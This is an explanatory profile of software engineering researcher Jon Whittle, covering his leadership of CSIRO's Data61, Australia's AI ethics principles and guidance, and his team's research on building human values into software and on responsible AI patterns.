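# Jon Whittle on responsible AI and building human values into software

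## Who is Jon Whittle, and what was his role in Australian AI policy?

Jon Whittle is a software engineering researcher who directed Data61, the digital research arm of Australia's national science agency CSIRO, from 27 July 2020 to 14 November 2025. He studies how developers can build what people care about, such as privacy or fairness, into software as deliberately as they build its functions. At CSIRO he co-wrote work that turns AI ethics principles into practices a company can follow. Data61 also housed Australia's National AI Centre in its first years and supplied expertise for the government's guidance on using AI. Short biographies tend to credit Whittle with founding things that ministers paid for and other people ran, which makes it harder to tell how much of this influence was his own.

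### Responsible AI, human values and the eight principles

Responsible AI means developing and using AI to benefit people and society while managing its risks. In its *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (2024), Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources similarly asks for AI that brings benefits "while minimising the risk of negative impact to people, groups, and wider society".

In his research, Whittle uses "human values" to mean what people consider important in life. The term is broader than ethics because it includes pleasure as well as honesty and equality. Whittle drew on the same idea when Donnellan (2020) interviewed him for CSIRO's website. He said that people from different disciplines consider different things important, and that a joint project should make those differences explicit early.

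AI ethics principles are short, high-level statements of what AI should respect. Australia has eight, which the government published on 7 November 2019. In plain words, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australia's AI Ethics Principles* (2019) cover:

- **Human, societal and environmental wellbeing:** AI should do some good for people, society and the environment.
- **Human-centred values:** it should respect human rights, diversity and people's freedom to decide for themselves.
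- **Fairness:** everyone should be able to use it, and it should not discriminate unfairly.
- **Privacy protection and security:** it should keep personal data private and safe.
- **Reliability and safety:** it should dependably do the job its makers intended.
- **Transparency and explainability:** people should be able to find out when they are dealing with AI, or when it significantly affects them.
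- **Contestability:** anyone it significantly affects should have a timely way to challenge the result.
- **Accountability:** identifiable people should answer for each stage of a system's life, and humans should be able to oversee it.

The principles are voluntary, and a development team would struggle to work from them directly because a programmer can't tell from "be fair" what to measure. Much of Whittle and his colleagues' work at CSIRO was an attempt to fill that gap, but he did not contribute to the principles themselves. Data61 wrote the discussion paper behind them, *Artificial Intelligence ethics framework*, and the government took public comments on it until 31 May 2019, more than a year before Whittle started.

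### From NASA to Monash

Whittle came to AI more or less by accident. On Melbourne Business School's podcast *In Business with AI* in 2026, he recalled finishing a mathematics degree at Oxford in around 1994 and spending about three hours in a careers library without finding anything he wanted to do. On his way out, he picked up a magazine with an advertisement for a master's in AI at Edinburgh. He took the master's and then a PhD, and his early work was on automated theorem proving, in which computers search for mathematical proofs.

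His supervisor then met some NASA researchers at a conference, and within three months Whittle was in California. Saxton's *Prof. Jon Whittle*, a speakers' bureau profile, credits him with helping NASA put AI into space. On the podcast, Whittle says more modestly that he worked with the people who did that, on projects such as Deep Space One, a probe that AI controlled for 24 hours. He told Riley, in *Data61's Whittle marks a change in focus*, that he spent six years at NASA in a software engineering research group.

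Whittle made his academic name in model-driven engineering. Engineers in this field describe a system in abstract models, then use automatic transformations to turn those models into more detailed ones and eventually into working code. A faulty transformation puts faults into everything it generates, so researchers look for ways to check the transformations. Whittle co-wrote a survey of these methods. According to Researchr's *Jon Whittle* page, the survey won a ten-year award for most influential paper in 2025 at MODELS, the field's main conference.

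After NASA he returned to British universities, and Lancaster University's *Professor Jon Whittle* page lists him as a former researcher. In the UK he ran a project, with about 90 small companies and public bodies, that designed technology with the people who would use it. The products included devices to help autistic adults manage social anxiety, tools for homeless people, and an app that tracked spending to encourage local trade. He told Donnellan that taking part in the design can help people as much as the product does. By 2020 he was describing his interest as engineering values and ethics into software by changing how developers work.

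By then he had moved to Melbourne, where he was Executive Dean of Information Technology at Monash University. CSIRO (2020) also names him as founding co-director of the university's Data Futures Institute, and Riley adds several other centres, including a joint venture with the Federal Police on AI and law enforcement. He told The Brilliant's *Jon Whittle versus AI* that most computing students take a single compulsory ethics subject and forget it. As dean, he looked at putting ethics into every computing subject so that it would come up in nearly every assignment. The Brilliant does not report whether he carried this out.

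### Data61 turns to AI

Data61 was four years old when Whittle took over. CSIRO had formed it by merging its digital research group with National ICT Australia, a research centre that was losing its federal funding. Data61's first head, Adrian Turner, came from Silicon Valley and held the title of chief executive. Whittle became "director", without a seat on CSIRO's executive team, and Riley read both changes as a step back from commercial ambitions. Whittle still led a large unit, with roughly 800 staff and affiliates according to The Brilliant.

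In May 2021, Data61 moved from broader digital research to a five-year strategy centred on AI. Whittle told staff on 17 May that around 70 jobs were at risk, according to The Canberra Times' *CSIRO data researchers face major job cuts*. CSIRO's *D61 statement* (2021), issued on 28 May, gave the same figure as an upper limit, said that redeployment would probably lower it, and promised about 100 new positions, including 30 for postdoctoral researchers.

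In an email to staff, Whittle called the plan for Data 61 "a reshaping and not a downsizing of our business unit" and forecast that headcount would be back to similar levels within two years, according to the CSIRO Staff Association's *Shock announcement puts nearly seventy Data 61 jobs on the block* (2021). The union also published management's breakdown, which listed approximately 57 potential redundancies and 8 contracts that might end early. The union's *CSIRO chief executive justifies Data 61 job cuts* (2021) reported that when a senator asked how long the new jobs would take to appear, CSIRO's chief executive, Larry Marshall, answered that it generally takes a year or two.

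The two sides mostly agreed on the numbers but disagreed about what they meant. The restructure, for example, broke up the team behind seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system) that is extremely hard to hack, and new AI posts, however many, do not replace a group like that. InnovationAus reported that the team's members would either move to AI projects or lose their jobs, while an independent foundation kept the software going. The federal Opposition called the plan a "dead end strategy". Russell Yardley, a former board member of National ICT Australia, defended it to InnovationAus, arguing that an agency with limited money cannot cover every field and has to make hard choices.

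Responsible AI was one of the areas Data61 chose to work on. When Whittle left, two CSIRO executives told staff in an email obtained by Information Age that he had "built Australia's largest Responsible AI team". A farewell message is weak evidence that the team was the largest, and the passages Information Age printed give no headcount. There is better evidence that the team was substantial. Its members published a catalogue of responsible AI patterns and a book with Whittle as a co-author. In December 2024, Data61 also joined the Australian Institute for Machine Learning and the South Australian government in setting up a Responsible AI Research Centre, according to CSIRO's *Landmark research centre positions Australia for a safe and responsible AI future*.

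### The National AI Centre

The federal government launched the National AI Centre on 14 December 2021 and placed it inside Data61, which Whittle led. In *Launch of National Artificial Intelligence Centre to back Australia's AI future*, the science minister, Price, presented the centre as part of a $124.1 million AI Action Plan. The centre's share was $53.8 million over four years, according to Sadler in *Govt poaches Microsoft AI head to lead new centre*. CSIRO hired its first director, Stela Solar, from Microsoft. In a CSIRO statement (2021), Whittle said the centre's purpose was to bring together and coordinate the country's AI expertise.

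Melbourne Business School's *Jon Whittle* page says he "founded" the centre, and Saxton also calls him its founder. The farewell email says he led its creation, which fits the record better. The centre featured in the strategy he announced in May 2021, and he ran the unit that set it up. But the government funded and launched the centre, and Solar ran it.

The centre set out to connect AI experts with businesses rather than build AI itself. At its first public event in 2022, Solar and Whittle presented three themes: AI at scale, responsible AI, and diversity and inclusion. The targets for 2024, which Brookes reported in *National AI Centre unveils plan to double skills, business adoption*, were for Australia to rise above the global average in AI skills, double business use of AI, and climb from 11th to 8th in a Stanford University index of national AI activity. Google signed up as the first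 foundation partner, a status that cost $250,000 a year.

Whittle's unit at CSIRO hosted the National AI Centre for about two and a half years before the centre moved to the industry department. The transfer took effect on 1 July 2024, according to CSIRO's *The National AI Centre has moved*. The 2024 federal budget had set aside $21.6 million over four years for a reshaped centre and an advisory board, both within the department, iTnews reported in *Government tables $40m for "safe and responsible" AI* (2024).

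### What the official guidance credits to CSIRO

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources published the centre's best-known product, the Voluntary AI Safety Standard, on 5 September 2024, two months after the move. Much of the groundwork dated from the CSIRO period. CSIRO and its partners had held at least a dozen roundtables on the standard by early 2024, according to InnovationAus' *CSIRO teams with UTS on AI safety standard*.

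The Standard has ten "guardrails", which cover areas such as risk management, testing, human control and record keeping. It focuses on deployers, organisations that use AI to provide a product or service, because they told the drafters they needed the most help. The first nine guardrails closely matched rules that the government was then considering making compulsory in high-risk settings.

Its successor, the National AI Centre's *Guidance for AI adoption* (2025), came out on 21 October 2025. It condenses the ten guardrails into six practices and gives more attention to developers:

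1. Decide who is accountable.
2. Understand impacts and plan accordingly.
3. Measure and manage risks.
4. Share essential information.
5. Test and monitor.
6. Maintain human control.

The advice on contestability became more concrete over time. Under the 2019 principle, people should have a timely way to challenge an AI system. The 2024 Standard makes the organisation responsible for providing one. Under the 2025 Guidance, the organisation should write the process down, decide when and how often it will communicate with people who complain, and make sure the staff who review complaints can start the redress process.

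Advice of this kind is not yet widely followed. The National AI Centre cites a 2025 survey in which 78% of respondents agreed with statements about ethical AI performance, but only 29% had adopted the relevant practices.

The acknowledgements in both documents are the best evidence of CSIRO's part. For the Standard, the National AI Centre thanks three partners, Data61, the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney, and the independent Gradient Institute, for their extensive knowledge and expertise. The centre's *Acknowledgements* for the Guidance name the same three and credit the Gradient Institute with developing the simpler version for small organisations. Data61's Privacy Technology Group makes the most specific claim, reporting in CSIRO's *Collaboration with the National AI Centre (NAIC)* that it led the sections on transparency and explainability.

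Whittle's name does not appear in these credits. He directed the unit whose staff did the work, and he may well have shaped it in ways that acknowledgements do not record, but nothing in the documents shows that he wrote either text. His own claim was fairly careful. He told The Brilliant that Data61 had "in part" led the way in translating the principles into practice.

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources has since withdrawn the 2024 Standard in favour of a set of "essential AI practices", which includes the 2025 Guidance. On 15 July 2026 the Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, announced mandatory national AI standards, with legislation to follow early in 2027. The law firm White & Case, in its *Australian AI Update* (2026), describes this as a reversal of the voluntary approach that Data61 had helped to put into words.

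### Staff losses, resignation and merger

Data61 was shrinking during Whittle's last two years. The CSIRO Staff Association dates the trouble to March 2024, when the unit's leaders briefed staff on a funding shortfall that could reduce operations by up to 20%. According to the union, CSIRO's executives then denied for months that they planned to cut jobs there, before acknowledging in November 2025 that the unit had lost 120 positions since July 2024.

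The union's breakdown lists 59 resignations, 42 fixed-term contracts that CSIRO did not renew, 7 retirements and 10 casual workers let go. These add up to 118, two short of the total of 120, which CSIRO would not confirm when InnovationAus asked in April 2026. Early-career researchers lost the most roles, with 28. The union calls the departures "shadow cuts", which is partly an argument, since half of the people on the list resigned and the figures don't show how many did so because they expected to lose their jobs anyway.

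Whittle's resignation became public in November 2025. He left on the 14th, the same day Marcus Zipper stepped down as director of manufacturing research. Neither Whittle nor CSIRO gave a reason, and Whittle did not respond to Information Age. Liming Zhu, one of his co-authors on responsible AI, became acting director. *CSIRO announces 300+ job cuts as part of restructure* (Davis, 2025) reports that four days later CSIRO announced more than 300 job cuts across the agency because its funding had not kept pace with rising costs.

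In April 2026 CSIRO confirmed that it would merge Data61 with its manufacturing unit. The union said Data61 had been "scrapped". CSIRO (2026) said the combined unit, CSIRO Technology, would strengthen the impact of both, and that the Data61 name would gradually disappear.

Whittle now works mainly with business leaders. He is a Professorial Fellow in AI at Melbourne Business School, where he teaches executives and MBA students. CSIRO's publishing arm published his *AI for Business* in 2026. Saxton also lists him as the founder of Goldilocks AI.

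## How can human values be built into software, and what have the studies found?

At Monash, Whittle and his colleagues looked for ways to operationalise human values, or turn them into steps, requirements and checks that a software team can use. Monash University's *Publications* page lists 17 papers on values in software, and Whittle is an author of all of them but the first author of only two.

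### The argument for stating values

Even when nobody on a project states its values, the team makes choices that affect them. In *A Case for Human Values in Software Engineering*, Whittle, Ferrario and colleagues (2019) give the example of Volkswagen, which deliberately designed emissions software that contradicted its own corporate value of "responsible thinking". The chief executive resigned, and within a year the share price had dropped by 30% and sales by 25%. Airlines' pricing systems, which follow supply and demand, caused unintended harm in 2017 when they raised fares for people fleeing Hurricane Irma.

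Volkswagen already had a stated value, so stating one is not enough. Whittle and colleagues argue that engineers also need a method for carrying a value through to the code, like those they have for security and performance.

Researchers in human-computer interaction have studied values in design since the late 1980s. One approach, value sensitive design, uses interviews, observation and focus groups to find out what people affected by a technology care about. Designers then use the findings to shape high-level decisions and manage conflicts. Whittle and colleagues borrow a good deal from this approach but object that it comes from social science and that nobody has translated it into programmers' own techniques. Shahin, Hussain and colleagues (2021), in *Operationalizing Human Values in Software Engineering*, add that value sensitive design applies to any technology but covers only the design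 stage, whereas software teams also have to write, test and update code.

Whittle and colleagues tested their ideas in three nine-month projects with not-for-profit customers. In one of them, Clasp, they worked with about fifty autistic adults and their carers and families on a device for tracking anxiety. Participants wanted to share information about their anxiety but feared embarrassment on social media. The team recorded this as "it won't embarrass me" in a "values portrait", a short text that spells out what a value means in a particular project. They then chose Diaspora over the well-known social networks. It lets people use invented names and spreads their data across independent servers.

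The team also attached reasons to requirements. Beneath "The system shall allow users to view and modify data collected", they noted that users needed to feel in control when reacting to stress. The researchers made one team member a "critical friend", whose job was to object when a design decision threatened an agreed value. Some of these objections led the team to change its mind.

Another project, Patchworks, produced a device that let homeless people get up-to-date information at public stations. The developers wanted to make something new, but the charity they worked with mainly needed a website, which was outside the project's scope. The team therefore put the charity in touch with a local web developer. Whittle and colleagues conclude that software can't satisfy every value and that teams should sometimes look for a remedy elsewhere.

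The researchers chose projects in which people already had clear ideas about their values, which makes the task easier. They describe the research as exploratory and say that commercial companies need further study. They report that the portraits "proved effective", but they did not compare these projects with similar ones without portraits, so it is hard to tell how much difference the technique made.

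### Schwartz's model

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz developed his model from surveys in dozens of countries. It has 58 values in ten categories:

| Category | What people who hold these values want | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | To think and act independently | Freedom, privacy |
| Stimulation | Excitement and novelty | Daring, a varied life |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for themselves | Enjoying life |
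| Achievement | Success by society's standards | Ambition, capability |
| Power | Status and control | Wealth, authority |
| Security | Safety and stability | Family security, social order |
| Conformity | To avoid upsetting others or breaking norms | Politeness, obedience |
| Tradition | To respect their culture or religion | Humility, devoutness |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people close to them | Honesty, helpfulness |
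| Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature | Equality, social justice |

Schwartz arranges the categories in a circle. Neighbouring categories tend to support each other, and those further apart tend to conflict, as self-direction does with tradition. He considers the values universal in the sense that every culture recognises them as legitimate, though people and societies differ in which ones they hold. The model is morally neutral, so wealth is as valid a value as social justice.

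Whittle's teams have used the model mainly to prompt discussion in projects and to classify papers or complaints in studies. Project participants can replace Schwartz's terms with words that suit them better, but the exact categories matter much more in the studies.

### One value from interview to test

The following example is hypothetical. Its setting comes from *A First Look at Human Values-Violation in App Reviews* (Obie, Hussain and colleagues, 2020), which describes a parking app whose users complained about sharing their location.

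1. **Interview:** A driver says she would like to pay by phone but doesn't want a company to know where she goes. The team identifies the value as privacy and writes in its portrait, "It won't keep track of me."
2. **Requirement:** "The app shall let users pay without sharing their phone's location. Why? To support privacy."
3. **Design choice:** Drivers type in the number on the parking sign. The app deletes each record once the period for disputing a fine has ended.
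4. **Test:** A tester blocks the app's access to location, pays for parking, and checks that the payment works and that no coordinates reach the company's server. A second test checks that the old records have gone.

Then a disabled driver asks the app to find the nearest accessible space. Finding it would serve helpfulness, which Schwartz's model places under benevolence, but the app can't easily do it without knowing where he is. The team could let him share his location for one search, after which the app would discard it. That protects privacy fairly well, but it adds a step for the person who most needs the app to be simple. The model helps the team name the conflict, but they still have to decide how to settle it.

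Passing the tests would show only that the app meets the requirement as written. The team would have to ask the first driver whether the requirement matches what she meant by privacy.

### Where methods are plentiful and where they are scarce

Shahin and colleagues, including Whittle, reviewed 51 studies and identified 51 methods, tools and other aids for building human values into software. Of these, 31 help teams capture values from stakeholders or other sources. Thirty-two can handle any value, while the other 19 target one or two. Only 14 have tools that automate at least part of the work.

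Most of the 51 address requirements and design. A team building the parking app would find plenty of published advice on interviews and requirements, but far less on tests.

Later researchers have also focused on the early stages. *Identifying human values from goal models* (2023) covers three trial applications in Pharaon, a European Union research project, and reports that nine of Schwartz's ten categories appeared in the written requirements, mostly in those about emotional goals. In *Applying Human Values Theory to Software Evolution*, Wilson (2023) reviews a study in which Emily Winter and Maria Angela Ferrario, one of Whittle's co-authors, tried two values tools with 27 practitioners during a month-long project. Winter and Ferrario list measuring values and tracking them over time among the field's remaining problems. In Whittle's old field, *Human Factors in Model-Driven Engineering*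 (2024) still describes human values as something developers have hardly considered explicitly.

### How much attention do researchers pay to values?

*A Study on the Prevalence of Human Values in Software Engineering Publications* (Perera, Mougouei and colleagues, 2019) checked whether the field neglects most values. Whittle was a co-author and led the Monash lab behind the study. Seven raters judged 1,350 papers published between 2015 and 2018 by two leading conferences and two leading journals. Two raters were assigned to each paper and judged it from its title, abstract and keywords.

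A pilot with 49 papers showed that raters could call almost any paper "helpful", because most research tries to help somebody. For the main study, they therefore counted a paper only if its main contribution was to define, refine, measure, deliver or validate a value in software.

The raters judged 216 papers, or 16%, relevant to values by that test. They rejected 1,105 and could not agree on 29. They found no papers for 35 of the 58 values. They agreed on a category for 195 papers, and 80 of those were about security.

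These results support the claim that researchers concentrate on a few values, but they don't show how much attention each value deserves. Schwartz's list includes "mature love", for example, and few people would expect many software conference papers about it. Perera and colleagues suggest that researchers may ignore such values because the values lack practical definitions.

Perera and colleagues calculated agreement between the raters after the raters had met to resolve their disagreements. On Fleiss' kappa, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, the raters scored 0.92 for relevance, 0.87 for category and 0.79 for the specific value. Because of the meeting, these scores don't measure how often two people working alone would agree. Even after discussion, the raters settled on a specific value for only 115 of the 216 papers.

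They also found that Schwartz's psychological model doesn't fit software perfectly. It puts privacy under self-direction, but the raters, most of whom had a software background, put 12 privacy papers under security. If they had followed the model strictly throughout, security would have had 55 papers instead of 80, and self-direction 21 instead of 6. Sustainability, a common topic in software research, is not one of the model's 58 values, so the raters put papers on it under "protecting the environment".

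Perera and colleagues accept that the model is "appropriate yet not ideal" and say researchers should adapt it to software. They argue that using an existing scheme reduced the risk of bias from inventing their own, and they published the counts both ways. This is a good defence of the 16% figure, which doesn't depend on where privacy belongs. It is a weaker defence of the ranking of categories, since the count for self-direction more than triples under the strict reading.

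### What do software practitioners say?

Hussain, Perera and colleagues (2022), in *Human Values in Software Engineering*, interviewed 31 practitioners at two organisations. In the abstract for their 2021 talk at ESEC/FSE, a software engineering conference, they reported that an organisation's culture significantly affects how its teams deal with values. Krishtul, Shahin and colleagues (2022), in *Human Values Violations in Stack Overflow*, summarise Hussain's advice as evolution rather than revolution. For instance, a company might add values to its personas, the imaginary users that guide its designers' work. Hussain, Shahin and colleagues (2021), in *How Can Human Values Be Addressed in Agile Methods?*, also start from existing practice, with a case study of SAFe, an agile framework.

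Both organisations in the interview study already had a strong values framework. The results therefore help show what committed organisations do, but they can't show how an ordinary company would manage.

In *Towards a Human Values Dashboard for Software Development* (2021), Nurwidyantoro, Hussain and colleagues, again including Whittle, interviewed another 15 practitioners. They showed the practitioners a mock-up of a dashboard that labels the values in a project's issue discussions, the online threads where people report bugs and propose changes. The first three interviewees saw all 58 values and were overwhelmed, so the researchers showed the others only six.

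The practitioners mostly recognised privacy and security, which they considered important in any application. They often asked what other values meant, and one developer was unsure about "achievements" and "capable". But some said they had already taken less familiar values into account. A systems analyst described designing software around the language, education, culture and finances of its users, who seem to have been farmers. Perhaps some practitioners consider values they can't name.

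Nurwidyantoro and colleagues acknowledge that a small set of values can't support a general ranking and that other practitioners might have answered differently. The interviewees had also seen only a mock-up of the tool when they said it would be useful.

The team later built the dashboard. For *Integrating human values in software development using a human values dashboard*, Nurwidyantoro, Shahin and colleagues (2023) trained a classifier on 1,097 hand-labelled issues. It found 74% of the issues that involved values, but only 58% of the issues it flagged involved them. It also couldn't identify which value was present, although practitioners in the first study had asked to rank values and filter issues by them. Ten new interviewees thought the dashboard could raise awareness and help teams prioritise, but warned that badly written issues could produce misleading results and that companies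 might not want to adopt it.

### Does a complaint show a value violation?

Whittle's teams call it a "value violation" when users or observers think software goes against a human value. Obie, Whittle and colleagues looked for such violations in 22,119 Google Play reviews of 12 apps, including TikTok, Minecraft and Tripadvisor.

Two of the researchers compiled a dictionary of keywords for 50 of Schwartz's values. For each review and each value, a program then calculated:

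*share = number of keywords for that value ÷ number of words in the review*

The program recorded a violation if the share was at least 5% and the review's tone was negative or neutral. The threshold was meant to stop a single stray word from triggering a match, but one keyword is enough in a review of fewer than twenty words.

The program flagged 5,851 reviews, or 26.5%. Benevolence accounted for 35.3% of the violations and self-direction for 25.6%, while tradition and conformity each made up less than 1%. On 709 reviews that the researchers had labelled themselves, 69% of the program's flags were correct (its precision), and it caught 83% of the violations they had found (its recall). If the same rates held for whole reviews across the full set, about 4,000 of the flagged reviews would contain violations, and the true share of reviews with violations would be about 22%.

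Some of the published examples show how the program went wrong. A Minecraft player complained that parrots made monster noises after the player had "tamed" them, and the program counted this as a violation of obedience. Another user couldn't "find" out how to delete notes, and the program counted this complaint under curiosity.

Better software could probably remove mistakes like these, but it would still be unclear when an ordinary fault becomes a value violation. Obie and colleagues argue that bugs and misunderstood requirements can violate values too. They quote a disabled user who couldn't find a hospital parking space and called the app "completely useless for me". This example is convincing because the fault affected the user's independence, but a user who can't delete a note is a less convincing one.

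Obie and colleagues generally call these violations "perceived". They recommend using reviews to find out what users want. For example, a complaint about an unannounced charge after a free trial can be read as a request for transparency. They consider this secondary to involving users from the start.

Reading by hand avoids false keyword matches but still depends on judgement. Krishtul and colleagues, who did not include Whittle, examined 2,000 comments on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, and concluded that 315 raised concerns about values. In one, a user warned that spammers could use some code to send thousands of unwanted emails. They classified this as a violation of pleasure, because spam annoys people, but another reader might easily have chosen privacy.

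### Whose values count?

Obie and colleagues warn that if nobody records what users value, the developers' own values will probably end up in the software. Developers also differ in their priorities. Winter, Forshaw and colleagues tried a values-ranking tool with 12 participants and describe their early findings in *Advancing the Study of Human Values in Software Engineering*. Obie and colleagues report that in related work by Winter, one of three types of software engineer ranked honesty and high quality below commercial success.

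Values also differ between users. Krishtul and colleagues describe a study Whittle co-wrote, which surveyed 193 female farmers in Bangladesh. Conformity and security were the most important categories to the farmers, and power, hedonism and stimulation the least. In the app reviews, conformity had the fewest violations. A team that set its priorities by counting English-language complaints about popular apps could therefore overlook a value that matters greatly to these farmers. *Investigating End-Users' Values in Agriculture Mobile Applications Development* (2022) argues that developers should begin by finding out what their end-users value.

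Whittle and colleagues found the usual methods of participatory design too slow for software and replaced them with "quick and dirty" versions. They argue that more extensive participation often doesn't produce a better result, but a short consultation can easily miss people with unusual needs.

Even after thorough consultation, a company may want profit while users want fairness. Schwartz's model can't be used to choose between these values, because both count as legitimate in it. Whittle and colleagues rely on discussion and compromise within the project, and they suggest that new laws may eventually force companies to consider human values.

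## How did Whittle and his CSIRO colleagues turn AI ethics principles into practice?

Australia's eight AI ethics principles leave engineers to work out how to apply them. Whittle and his colleagues first asked CSIRO's own scientists how they were handling this. They then collected practices that companies and researchers had proposed or tried, and wrote them up as patterns for other teams to reuse.

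### What a principle leaves out

In 2023 ATSE, Australia's academy of technology and engineering, published Whittle's essay *What is responsible AI anyway?* He suggests that an organisation should define responsible AI for its own circumstances and then ask whether the definition is "specific enough to be falsifiable". "Our software treats people fairly" is too vague because no result would clearly contradict it, whereas an auditor could disprove "Our software approves loans for equally creditworthy men and women at the same rate".

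Whittle also treats responsibility as a matter of degree. He writes that the effort put into ChatGPT's guardrails is evidence of a responsible approach, though the remaining bias counts against that.

Whittle divides the risks of AI into risks from using it, risks from how people develop it, and broader harms to society. He calls the broader harms the hardest to manage and arguably the most important to understand. His examples include the environmental cost of running ChatGPT and the low-paid workers in Africa who labelled violent, sexist and racist text for its training. Most of the methods he and his CSIRO colleagues later published deal with a single system and the organisation behind it, so they are less useful for addressing these broader harms.

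### What CSIRO's developers found difficult

For *AI Ethics Principles in Practice* (2021), Sanderson, Douglas and colleagues interviewed 21 CSIRO scientists and engineers between February and April 2021. Whittle was the fifth of ten authors. Each participant read a summary of the eight principles, picked the three or four most relevant to their work, and explained how they dealt with those principles. The median interview lasted about 37 minutes.

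The participants often found that following one principle meant giving up some of another, or some of the system's accuracy. Protecting people's data could make a model less useful, because models generally learn more from richer data. One participant had chosen an explainable model over a more accurate one that would have been harder to explain. Another said that developers often don't publish their source code because tidying and maintaining it costs money and publishing it usually reduces its commercial value.

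Some principles were hard to apply even on their own. Participants pointed out that fairness has several definitions and measures, and that choosing between them is partly a question of values. On accountability, some held developers and users equally responsible for what a system does, while others thought developers could hardly be held responsible for uses they didn't control. Participants also struggled to identify human-centred values in their own systems. Those who raised this principle mostly worked with Indigenous Australians, and they suggested designing systems jointly with the communities concerned.

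Sanderson and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't have to settle these conflicts alone. They recommend that organisations train their staff, plan for ethics at the start of each project, give developers practical design notes, make responsible AI part of their digital strategy, and set a policy on which uses of AI they permit. They also suggest reusable patterns as part of the design notes, citing early work on such patterns by Qinghua Lu, Whittle and others at CSIRO.

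The participants all worked for one public research agency, and 12 of the 21 led teams or groups. A junior programmer at a commercial company might have described different problems. Participants also discussed only the principles they had picked, so the others were not necessarily easy to apply.

### How Lu and colleagues built the pattern catalogue

For decades, software engineers have written patterns, each describing a recurring problem and a reusable solution with its benefits and drawbacks. *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) applied this format to responsible AI. Whittle was the fourth of six authors, and *ACM Computing Surveys* published the work in 2024.

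They searched for academic papers and "grey literature", such as company and government web pages, because much industrial practice never appears in journals. They took many of their search terms from Australia's eight principles and included material up to 31 July 2022. They excluded papers that discussed only high-level principles or only algorithms. This left 205 academic items and 69 grey ones. Microsoft's website, for instance, counted as one item although it offered 13 relevant tools.

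When the researchers found the same idea in several places, they could turn it into a pattern. For example, they found a few papers on protecting privacy by training a model on people's own devices and sending only the model's updates to a central server. This became the "federated learner" pattern. The full entry for each pattern has seven parts: context, problem, solution, benefits, drawbacks, related patterns and known uses.

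Lu and colleagues sort the patterns into three groups:

- **Governance** patterns are for regulators, managers and development teams. They range from laws and certification to ethics committees and staff training.
- **Process** patterns follow a development project from requirements through design, coding and testing to operation. One asks whether the product needs AI at all, since a simpler method may be cheaper and more predictable.
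- **Product** patterns are features of the system itself, such as a switch that lets a person turn the AI off or override it.

The paper describes 24 governance patterns, 17 process patterns and 14 product patterns. *Developing Responsible Chatbots for Financial Services* (2023), which applies the catalogue to banking chatbots, reports 22 product patterns and 63 patterns in total.

Lu and colleagues also list 40 tools from Microsoft, Google, IBM, Meta and Amazon. Most address principles that engineers can measure within a model, such as privacy or fairness. Only two address contestability, and none addresses human-centred values or wellbeing. This supports their argument that companies had put most of their effort into the principles that were easiest to handle mathematically.

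### Three patterns in a CV-screening tool

The table summarises one pattern from each group, as Lu and colleagues describe it.

| Pattern | Problem | Solution | Benefits | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical risk assessment (governance) | AI regulation is at an early stage, but organisations already face ethical risks | Extend the existing IT risk framework to cover AI ethics, or design a new one | May prevent most incidents and makes staff more aware | Often happens only once and relies on subjective judgement |
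| Verifiable ethical requirement (process) | Principles are abstract and don't refer to a particular product | Write each requirement so that a person or machine can check it | Brings ethics in from the start and makes it testable | Some values are hard to measure, and requirements can conflict |
| Ethical black box (product) | After an accident or near miss, investigators need to know what the system did and why | Keep a continuous record of its data, decisions and effects | Provides evidence and helps developers improve the system | Somebody has to decide what to record and where to keep it |

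A hypothetical retailer wants software that reads CVs and shortlists applicants for store manager jobs. The software will learn from the company's past hiring decisions.

**The risk assessment** comes first. A recruiter, a lawyer and a developer list what could go wrong. They worry most that the software will copy past managers' dislike of career breaks, which would mainly hurt women. They rate this risk "medium" but have no data to support it. Six months later, the retailer starts using the software to hire warehouse staff without repeating the assessment. Participants in Sanderson and colleagues' study also described people using AI in settings its developers hadn't planned for.

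**The requirement** turns the worry into something the team can test: "Among applicants whom recruiters judge suitable, the software shall shortlist women and men at rates no more than five percentage points apart." The team tests the software on 200 suitable women and 200 suitable men. It shortlists 130 of the women (65%) and 150 of the men (75%), so it fails. The developers find that it penalises gaps in employment, remove the penalty, and test again. The software then shortlists 150 of each, so it passes.

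The software now passes, but a different measure of fairness would give a different result. Suppose the 200 suitable women came from 500 female applicants and the 200 suitable men from 400 male applicants, and that the software shortlists nobody unsuitable. It shortlists 30% of all the women and 37.5% of all the men, a gap of 7.5 percentage points. The pattern calls for a criterion that the team can check, but doesn't specify which criterion is right.

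**The black box** keeps a record of the software's decisions once it is in use. When a rejected applicant complains, the retailer can look up the version of the software, the information it extracted from her CV, its score and the recruiter's final decision. In her case, the software had read four years of part-time work as unemployment. The retailer can correct her result and search for other people with the same problem. It has reason to keep these records so that it can account for its decisions, but they also contain personal details about thousands of applicants, which is a privacy reason to delete them.

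The patterns work better together than separately. Without the risk assessment, the team might not have thought to test for a gap between men and women. Without the black box, they would have learned of the misread CV only if somebody had checked it by hand.

The black box is one of the less established patterns. Aircraft have carried flight recorders for decades, but the only AI example Lu and colleagues name is RoboTIPS, a research project that aimed to develop one for social robots. Some entries in the catalogue are therefore promising proposals that are not yet widely used.

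### The book

Lu, Zhu, Whittle and Xiwei Xu published *Responsible AI: Best Practices for Creating Trustworthy AI Systems* with Addison-Wesley in 2023. Whittle writes in his ATSE essay that the book uses the catalogue's three groups as dimensions of responsible AI, and he turns each into questions for a business. Under governance, he asks where the organisation already uses AI and whether it has the right to use the training data. Under process, he asks whether staff feel safe enough to speak up. Under product, he suggests holding back new AI features until they are proven in the field.

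The book also defines responsible AI more fully than Lu and colleagues' catalogue, which refers to the ethical development of AI for the good of people, society and the environment. The book's definition covers the use of AI as well, with the aim of bringing "benefits to individuals, groups and the wider society while minimising the risk" of harm. The Voluntary AI Safety Standard, which Data61 helped to prepare, later used almost the same words, so the phrase may well have come from the book or from the people who wrote it. This is slight evidence that the CSIRO team's work influenced official guidance, though it doesn't show which author was responsible.

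### The Question Bank

A team can't choose a pattern until it knows what might go wrong. When Lu and colleagues published the catalogue, they were already building a bank of questions to help organisations find risks, and the patterns were to be one source of remedies. *Responsible AI Question Bank* (Lee, Perera and colleagues, 2024) describes the result. Whittle is the last of its eight authors.

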